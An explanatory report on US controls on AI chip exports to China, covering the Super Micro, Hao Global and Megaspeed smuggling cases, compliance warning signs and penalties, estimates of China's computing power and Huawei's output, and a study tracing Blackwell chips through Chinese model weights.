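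Prosecutors allege that the defendants lied about the end user. They say the defendants had a South-East Asian firm, called "Company-1" in the indictment, order servers as if for itself. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Nobody involved had a licence.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. Auditors who visited its warehouses were meant to find thousands of non-working replica servers. According to the indictment, as reported by Scannell (2026)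 in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, Sun photographed the replicas during one audit while an auditor was away enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

Prosecutors say the defendants also prepared replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Replicas can fool an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels, but asking to see a random sample of machines running would expose them. The Department of Justice does not say what first alerted investigators. Its evidence includes encrypted messages and warehouse camera footage of Sun and another broker relabelling the replicas.

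Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They have not said how much of the rest was diverted. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion purchase total as the value of the diverted servers.

The AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for exports to South-East Asia from mid-May that year. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, Liaw wrote to a Company-1 executive in January: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" BIS never enforced the rule, but announcing it four months ahead may have brought the diversion forward.

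*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the allegations against both remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme, although Gerut (2026) notes that the company had broken export rules before. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to cover up server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that they include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees.

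### Convictions in Texas and charges in Singapore

In an earlier American case, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports, the Justice Department announced in December 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. False shipping papers misdescribed the goods and concealed where they were going. Such papers get past customs because officers open few of the boxes that pass through a port. Payments are harder to disguise, and investigators traced more than $50 million of the funding to China.

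Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but a buyer who lies to a supplier about where servers will go may be committing fraud under Singapore law. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore charged four individuals and companies between February 2025 and July 2026 with offences including fraud by false representation in server purchases.

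By mid-November 2026 the United States had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

### Megaspeed

The investigation that has drawn the most attention concerns Megaspeed. The Singapore cloud company, which began as an offshoot of a Chinese games business, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The $4.6 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records. The US government is investigating who really owns Megaspeed and whether it moved chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the investigation had produced no criminal charges by early December 2026.

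Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, its former chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the inquiry. The joint statement does not include what the agents found on the visit.

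Singapore had started a separate investigation in February 2025. Its police are investigating several companies that bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, to find out whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over those declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed and barred her from returning to Singapore. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. Singapore says that Super Micro, which supplied servers, has cooperated only to a limited extent, and that Washington has given little help despite repeated requests.

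On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for licence applications covering any item subject to the EAR. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the notice, which cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or could become, involved in diversion. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba unit, and that Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

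Critics asked why the listing came 17 months after the visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the delay. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that the entries were the first since October 2025, and that the administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies to avoid angering Beijing. Nvidia's refusal to sell limited the harm in the meantime, but it did not bind resellers or other chip makers.

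Chris McGuire also objected that BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such listings to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made (Gulf News, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). BIS is right about chips like the H200, because the worldwide foreign direct product rule already covers them. The missing footnote matters for less powerful foreign-made chips and networking parts, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. Malaysia has said it will advise its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. This may hurt Megaspeed more than the US listing, because the equipment it already owns needs somewhere to run.

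### Jensen Huang's resignation

Megaspeed became front-page news in November 2026 because Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang (the two are not related). US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing calls groundless. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites CNN for the Attorney General's statement that investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump assured it that his return posed no threat to national security. BIS listed Megaspeed the same day.

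The affair raises a question about Nvidia's checks on a large customer, which the company is investigating, but it is not evidence of where any server went. Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June 2025, while Huang was still in charge.

Licence records show that in April 2026 Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s, worth about $1.1 billion at $27,000 each, to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. The conservative news site RedState (2026), drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that Alice Huang's sister has a large stake in Lettall's parent company. The group that now owns the parent also controls a maker of components for Chinese missiles. Like all the other applications, this one rated the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and will not.

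### Renting in Malaysia and smuggling from Malaysia

Before November 2026, the same chips in the same Malaysian building could be lawful or part of a crime, depending on facts a visitor could not see. The table assumes that a Malaysian company buys H200s from an American supplier.

| What happens to the chips | Position before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| They stay in Johor, and a Chinese internet company rents some of them for civilian work | No licence needed |
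| They stay in Johor, and a Chinese company rents more than half of the computing power | Most exporters thought no licence was necessary; BIS now says it always was |
| They stay in Johor, and the supplier knows a tenant will train a model for Chinese military intelligence | Licence needed |
| They stay in Johor, but the Malaysian buyer's ultimate parent is in China | Licence needed since November 2023 |
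| The buyer sends them to Shenzhen | Licence needed; without one, this is smuggling |

Senator Maria Cantwell complained to the Commerce Department on 15 November that it had left the rental route open, citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips overseas. If those reports are right, the companies may not have broken any rule in force at the time.

Megaspeed's ownership could matter as much as whether it smuggled chips. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, its suppliers needed a licence for every advanced server supplied to it since November 2023, even those that never left Malaysia. If not, renting to Alibaba was probably lawful, and the case depends on whether any chips physically went to China.

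### Applying BIS's warning signs to an order

On 13 May 2025, after weeks in which Company-1 allegedly sent $510 million of servers to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists 11 warning signs and seven recommended checks. They cover the buyer's history, address, website and ownership, the recipient's business, and whether the data centre can run the hardware.

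Suppose that in December 2026 an American distributor receives an order from Selat Lumen, a fictional cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, for 200 servers with eight H200s each, worth about $60 million. The distributor's compliance officer finds the following.

| Finding | BIS's warning sign | What the officer makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| The company dates from March 2024 | No advanced chips bought before October 2022 | Weak: true of many honest start-ups |
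| The English website offers AI computing; the Chinese one describes a trader in phone parts | Differences between language versions | Serious: the business may not be real |
| The delivery address is a freight forwarder's warehouse | The recipient's business does not fit the goods | Ask where the servers will be installed |
| The owner is an offshore holding company, and Selat Lumen will not name the parent | Headquarters of the ultimate parent unknown | Stop: the headquarters test has no answer |
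| The data centre confirms a lease for 500 kilowatts | Not enough power, cooling or space | Stop: the order needs four times that |
| Selat Lumen will not say whether its cloud customers are Chinese | Cannot confirm where its users are headquartered | Stop: the remote-access rule may apply too |

The power figure is the most useful because it is hard to explain away. At 10 kilowatts each, the 200 servers need 2 megawatts before cooling. The lease would supply enough power for only 50 of them, leaving 150 servers, or 1,200 GPUs, that could not run there.

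Selat Lumen might respond with a second lease. The officer should confirm it directly with the data centre, since the false leases in the Super Micro case allegedly came through the customer. BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data centre and visiting it, or sending an independent auditor. It also forbids sellers to "self-blind", so the officer cannot end the review before the answers arrive. Orders like this one to Malaysia have needed a licence since November in any case, and the distributor would have to include what it knows in the application. If Selat Lumen still will not name its parent, the distributor should turn the order down.

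Super Micro's staff noticed the problem with Company-1, but prosecutors say colleagues with an interest in the sales got the holds lifted. For its checks to work, a company therefore needs a compliance officer whom the sales department cannot overrule.

### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

Each defendant in the Super Micro case faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, and up to five years on each of two other counts, conspiracy to smuggle and conspiracy to defraud the United States. Judges usually impose much less than these maximums. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction or, on small sales, a fixed sum of roughly $375,000.

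BIS can also ban a company from exporting. The May 2025 guidance states explicitly that BIS may add a foreign company to the Entity List even if the company has broken no rules.

Voluntary disclosure roughly halves the starting point for a civil penalty. Suppose the distributor had shipped the $60 million order without the licence it needed. Under the penalty guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, the calculation would begin here:

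| | Reported voluntarily | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | up to $30 million | up to $60 million |
| Egregious violation | up to $60 million | up to $120 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as the company's record and cooperation. Under a separate Justice Department policy, a company that reports, cooperates and corrects the problem can often avoid prosecution. Reporting to one agency does not resolve the case with the other, and Bosch's recent $36 million BIS penalty came with a separate Justice Department resolution.

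A disclosure earns this credit only if the government receives it before learning of the violation from another source. A small reseller may lose the chance without knowing it. When Commerce asked Nvidia about its indirect sales to Megaspeed, for example, the request covered sales by distributors that the government may not have contacted.

Disclosure also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Once a seller knows that its servers are in China illegally, it needs permission to repair them, update them or sell parts for them, and it has to explain to BIS why it missed the signs. A company that honestly believed its customer may still be better off reporting the sale, since the five-year limit on penalty cases gives investigators a long time to find it.

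The joint statement also says that BIS's monetary penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. That figure covers all export cases, not only chips, and a few large settlements can produce such an increase even if BIS catches no more violations.

### How many chips reached China

No government has published an estimate of the number of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate, published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It relied heavily on press reports of smuggling, and its range is wide because so little can be observed directly. In July 2025 the Financial Times found, from sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in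 the three months after the H20 ban. That is a minimum for one period and cannot simply be multiplied into an annual total.

The court cases provide a rough check on the think tank's estimate. If an eight-GPU server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case held about 8,000 to 14,000 GPUs, and Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases held 40,000 to 67,000. An FBI official's reference to "hundreds of servers" in the Justice Department's announcement looks too low, since $510 million would buy more than 1,000. The think tank's lower limit of 10,000 GPUs for 2024 would be too low if a quarter of Company-1's purchases fell in that year and went to China. At the same prices, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion represents 74,000 to 123,000 GPUs, but adding them would be a mistake because much of that equipment may have stayed in data centres outside China.

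Counts of known cases understate the amount of smuggling because investigators find only some of it. Estimates based on traders' offers can overstate it because several dealers may advertise the same servers and some have none to sell.

Nvidia's position has changed as the cases have accumulated. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, a claim that no longer holds after the guilty pleas of Hsu and Sun. Nvidia later argued that the known diversion is insignificant, which concedes that it happens. Jacobs's *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* reports that Nvidia also argues smuggled servers do not last because they get no official support or software updates. This is partly true, since a large cluster needs regular maintenance. But a GPU does not stop working when its warranty lapses, and Reuters found in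 July 2025 that small workshops in Shenzhen were doing steady business repairing banned Nvidia chips.

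## What the controls have done to China's computing power

Chinese AI developers get computing power by importing chips legally, smuggling them, renting them abroad or buying Chinese ones. BIS wrote the licence requirement to limit the total computing power available to China's armed forces and to companies building the most advanced models. Researchers agree that China has far less than the United States, but their estimates of the amount differ by a factor of two or more. None of the estimates separates out military use, so the evidence is much more informative about frontier AI than about the military uses that BIS cited in 2022.

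### Estimates of China's computing power

Most researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8 bits by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.3 and an H200 as one. The unit doesn't account for memory, software or the links between chips, so it probably overstates what Chinese processors can do in practice.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Epoch AI divided estimated sales of the leading chips, including Huawei's, among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' figures. It left out chips rented abroad and smuggled chips. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points, based on the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*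 (2026).

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI computing power added since 2022 at about 10 percent, and the United States' share at 72 percent. That calculation uses customs records and Chinese production, so it counts chips by location, regardless of who owns them. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an earlier Epoch figure of 15 percent. The 15, 10 and 5 percent figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds, since they include only systems that researchers could verify.

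Estimates of the absolute amount vary more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted legal shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud rentals in April 2026 and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion article, by a colleague who had not seen that result, worked from demand instead. It estimated that Chinese AI services would keep about 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Because chips serving users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, the services need 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The author assumed that only a fifth of China's chips are operating at any moment, and so multiplied the total by five to get 2.8 million.

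The match is less reassuring than it looks because the author's range for the last assumption is 10 to 30 percent, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, put the total at 4.6 million in 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips supplying about 65 percent, according to ServerNews. In November ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, roughly a fifth of their supply, which implies a total of about 6 million.

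| Estimate | Date | H100-equivalents | Includes chips rented abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | about 1.9 million (implied) | No |
| ChinaTalk, supply and demand | April 2026 | 2.7 to 2.8 million | Yes |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | 2026 | 4.6 million | Yes |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | about 6 million (implied) | Yes |

New chips can explain only part of the rise from April to November. Huawei's output for the whole year, the growth of the Johor and Batam sites from January to October, and the licensed H200s that Nvidia sold total less than 2 million. Changes in method probably account for much of the rest.

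The Institute for Progress also estimates that rentals supply nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If so, more than two-fifths of that computing power comes through routes that avoided a licence decision. Most exporters thought the rentals were lawful, so this share reflects how narrow the licence requirement was before November 2026 as much as how often people broke it.

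### What Huawei can make

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI chips that Chinese companies own, measured by rated speed and excluding smuggled chips. Its best processor of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is half the TPP of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth of the B300's.

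Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Researchers reached the figure by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
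| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

These chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch's uncertainty range.

About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. In an extreme case Epoch tested, where Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, Huawei's output would still be only about 11 percent of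 Nvidia's.

This shortage comes from other controls, not from the licence requirement for GPUs. Huawei is short of memory because of the control on HBM, and its processors are weaker largely because the United States and its allies restrict the machines that make advanced chips. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relies on, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the manufacturer of Nvidia's newest GPUs does. Lifting those other controls would improve China's position considerably, even if Washington kept the GPU rules.

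Peak speed also matters less if developers struggle to use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. More recently, a Huawei-led team reported using 910C chips for the later stage of training on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models*). That is progress, but the later stage adjusts an existing model and usually takes less computing than the first.

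Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* covers the 4,000 most-downloaded open models as of May 2026. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only prominent lab that the researchers found using Huawei's Ascend chips. Many developers do not disclose their hardware, and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose their use of either Nvidia or Huawei chips.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

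A study published on 12 November 2026 looked for evidence of the hardware in the models themselves. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, examined models whose developers had published the weights (Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*). He concluded that six recent ones show signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips: two DeepSeek V4 models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash.

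Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, the most widely used software for this, shares the work among the GPU's processing units, so the number of units determines where each value lands. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first unit fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 units share the job, but positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 do.

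Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 of these units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152 (Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*). Training overwrites almost all the starting values, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. Anyone who can recover the seed from the surviving values can also recover the layout.

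DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. A search that large will find some matches by luck, so he tested the best candidates on weights he had kept out of the search. By his calculation, luck could produce a match about 8 standard deviations from random. The weakest of the six models scored 49 standard deviations.

He then ran the same software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training had partly altered 8 of the other rows, and the remaining 16 still correlated strongly. A Hopper H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values of the older DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

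Other explanations remain for parts of the result:

- **AMD chips.** An AMD MI300X can produce the same layout if someone switches off half or more of its units. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from finer numerical details and thinks it very unlikely for the other five. AMD's chip needs a licence for China as well, so this explanation would not show that the controls had worked.
- **Training on something else.** The traces show which chip created the starting values, which takes far less time than training. A developer could have used one Blackwell server for that step and other chips afterwards, although it would have had little reason to.
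- **Renting.** The developers may have used Blackwells in data centres abroad, which was generally lawful before November.

The study therefore, in its own words, "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", but it cannot show where the chips were. A US official told Reuters in February that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells and probably kept them at its own data centre in China (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Neither account comes with published technical evidence of where the chips were.

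DePue also estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These estimates depend on guesses about how long training took, how much data it used and how efficiently the chips ran, and the authors say they are not confident in them. If the estimates are roughly right, the five runs used the equivalent of about 27,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of the Institute for Progress's total for China.

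A limit on the national total can therefore leave plenty of computing power for a few good models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had made this argument, stating that export controls affect an entire ecosystem more easily than individual training runs. The November rule does cover runs of this size abroad, since 4,500 B200s have a total TPP more than 13 times the rule's limit.

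### What Chinese companies say limits them

After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. He said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express). Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said Alibaba's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years, and that the company would train more of its Qwen models on chips designed by its subsidiary T-Head.

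Some of these companies had described shortages well before November. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of Chinese labs, concludes that a lack of computing power is holding the labs back. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* offers evidence independent of executives' accounts. ByteDance advertised for an engineer with expertise in Nvidia's CUDA software to run its main system for serving AI models.

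Company statements may not be fully reliable, because a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a late model and executives have reasons to sound confident. Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long".

Chinese AI leaders see problems besides chips. One told a conference that Chinese teams were expert at getting the most from a few GPUs but lacked the "risk-taking spirit" to invent the next approach (eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). Chan, a researcher who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April, attributed the shortage of computing power at Chinese start-ups to both US controls and limited capital.

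### Beijing's limits and other causes

Beijing's restrictions make the effect of the American ones hard to isolate. By May 2026 BIS had approved H200s and MI325Xs equivalent to about 976,000 H100s, more than Huawei's estimated output for the year, but Beijing has let in few of them. Chinese restrictions therefore limited imports of chips of this class more than American ones did in 2026. The American presumption of denial was the tighter limit on Blackwells, though Beijing might have restricted those as well.

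ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese import policy would not have stopped these chips, so this case shows the effect of the US requirement more directly. BIS returned the applications without action. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies already rent abroad. The companies may have asked for more chips than they expected to get, so 1.12 million is an upper limit on the number they lost because of the decision.

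Beijing's industrial policy has also allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), so some of the chips that did arrive were wasted. The report also notes that private AI investment in China trails America's, so some of the gap would exist without any controls.

No estimate can show what China would have bought if the United States had never required a licence. Beijing's push for self-sufficiency adds to the difficulty, because it began before the controls but is also partly a reaction to them.

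### Whether the controls preserve an American lead

Anthropic, an American AI company, argues that tighter controls now could secure a commanding lead in AI for democracies by 2028. The argument holds only if the best AI requires very large amounts of computing power, China cannot make enough of it, and American rules can keep China from getting the rest elsewhere. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter controls, but that does not make the argument wrong.

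The evidence is strongest for the claim about Chinese chip production. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia, and Epoch's forecast supports this. The evidence that the controls have kept chips out of China is weaker, given how much computing power China has rented and smuggled.

The least certain link is the one between computing power and model capability. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. If leading developers quadrupled their computing power each year, a 16-fold shortage would put China two years behind. The institute attributes much of China's smaller lag than this estimate to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. China has rejected American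 accusations that its companies do this maliciously.

Supporters of controls reasonably answer that a company that copies a stronger model still needs chips to serve it to millions of users and to run the experiments that lead to new methods. ChinaTalk has tried to estimate how much the November rule adds to the lead in computing power. In its model, blocking another tenth of China's rented capacity delays Chinese frontier computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips and does not predict how good the resulting AI will be. Uncertainty about how much capacity the rule will reach accounts for about half the spread in the model's results.

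Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that Chinese models have consistently trailed US models in evaluations over the past year, but that people in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough. Without a target, supporters of the controls can cite a small gap as proof that the controls need tightening and a large gap as proof that they work.

### Whether they build up Chinese rivals

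Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chip makers customers they would otherwise have lacked, that those customers help them improve, and that American firms lose the market for good. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the controls as a blockade that became "a catalyst". Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, reaching a fifth in 2025, according to the broker Everbright Securities. The bank UBS expects domestic chip makers to supply nearly 90 percent of the market in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

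Chinese companies have sold more and Nvidia has sold less, and both changes raise the Chinese companies' market share. Huawei's early Ascend chips date from 2018, four years before the GPU controls. The best reply to critics of the controls is that Huawei is short of memory and factory capacity, so it cannot make many more chips, even with extra orders, until those shortages ease.

The argument is stronger over a longer period. Epoch describes a cycle in which Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in the software, Huawei can fix them, and each improvement attracts more users. Nvidia's software became dominant through a similar process. Epoch thinks this cycle has barely begun at Huawei, and that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

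The lost sales are real but hard to assign to one government, since Washington and Beijing have each blocked Nvidia's sales at different times.

### Whether selling older chips keeps China dependent

The Trump administration has hoped to keep Chinese developers on American technology by selling them chips less advanced than the best ones. David Sacks was a leading advocate of this approach while he was the White House adviser on AI. This approach depends on the assumptions that Chinese companies prefer American chips if they can buy them, that their purchases deprive Huawei of money and software experience, and that Beijing will let them buy.

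The job advertisements and DeepSeek's return to Nvidia support the first assumption, but Beijing has undermined the last. In September 2025, after Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's weaker chips and Huawei announced ambitious new ones, Sacks concluded that "China is not desperate for our chips". Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* argues that Beijing was bluffing to obtain stronger chips, because Huawei lacked the memory to make what it had promised. The memory estimates support the point about Huawei. But if Beijing was bluffing, it then held back most of the stronger chips, the H200s, that Washington went on to approve.

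Calling the H200 "older" is also misleading. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* notes that it outperforms any chip China can make. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still used mainly Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Selling H200s therefore gives China more computing power immediately, in return for a dependence on US chips that may not last. A company that owns its H200s can keep running them if Washington later stops selling, so the United States could threaten only to cut off future supplies, spare parts and software support.

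### Whether licensed chips free Chinese ones for military use

Opponents of H200 sales also argue that a licensed chip can help China's armed forces without reaching them. The armed forces would rather use Chinese chips, which Washington cannot cut off, but those chips are scarce and civilian companies compete for them. When an internet company receives an H200, it no longer needs some of the Chinese chips it would have bought, and on paper one H200 does the work of two Ascend 950s.

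If this is right, the conditions on H200 licences cannot prevent it. The military would still gain even if the buyer were civilian, its End-User Statement were accurate and its servers were where it said they would be.

The argument depends on the armed forces having to wait for chips. If Beijing already puts military orders ahead of civilian ones, the military gets what it needs either way, and a licensed H200 adds only to civilian computing power. Huawei's estimated output of 1.5 million chips this year would also cover a large military order without imports. In July, officials advised companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for running models, which suggests that Beijing manages the two supplies together. The advice does not show where the Chinese chips went, and no public source reports how many the armed forces buy or whether they have had too few.
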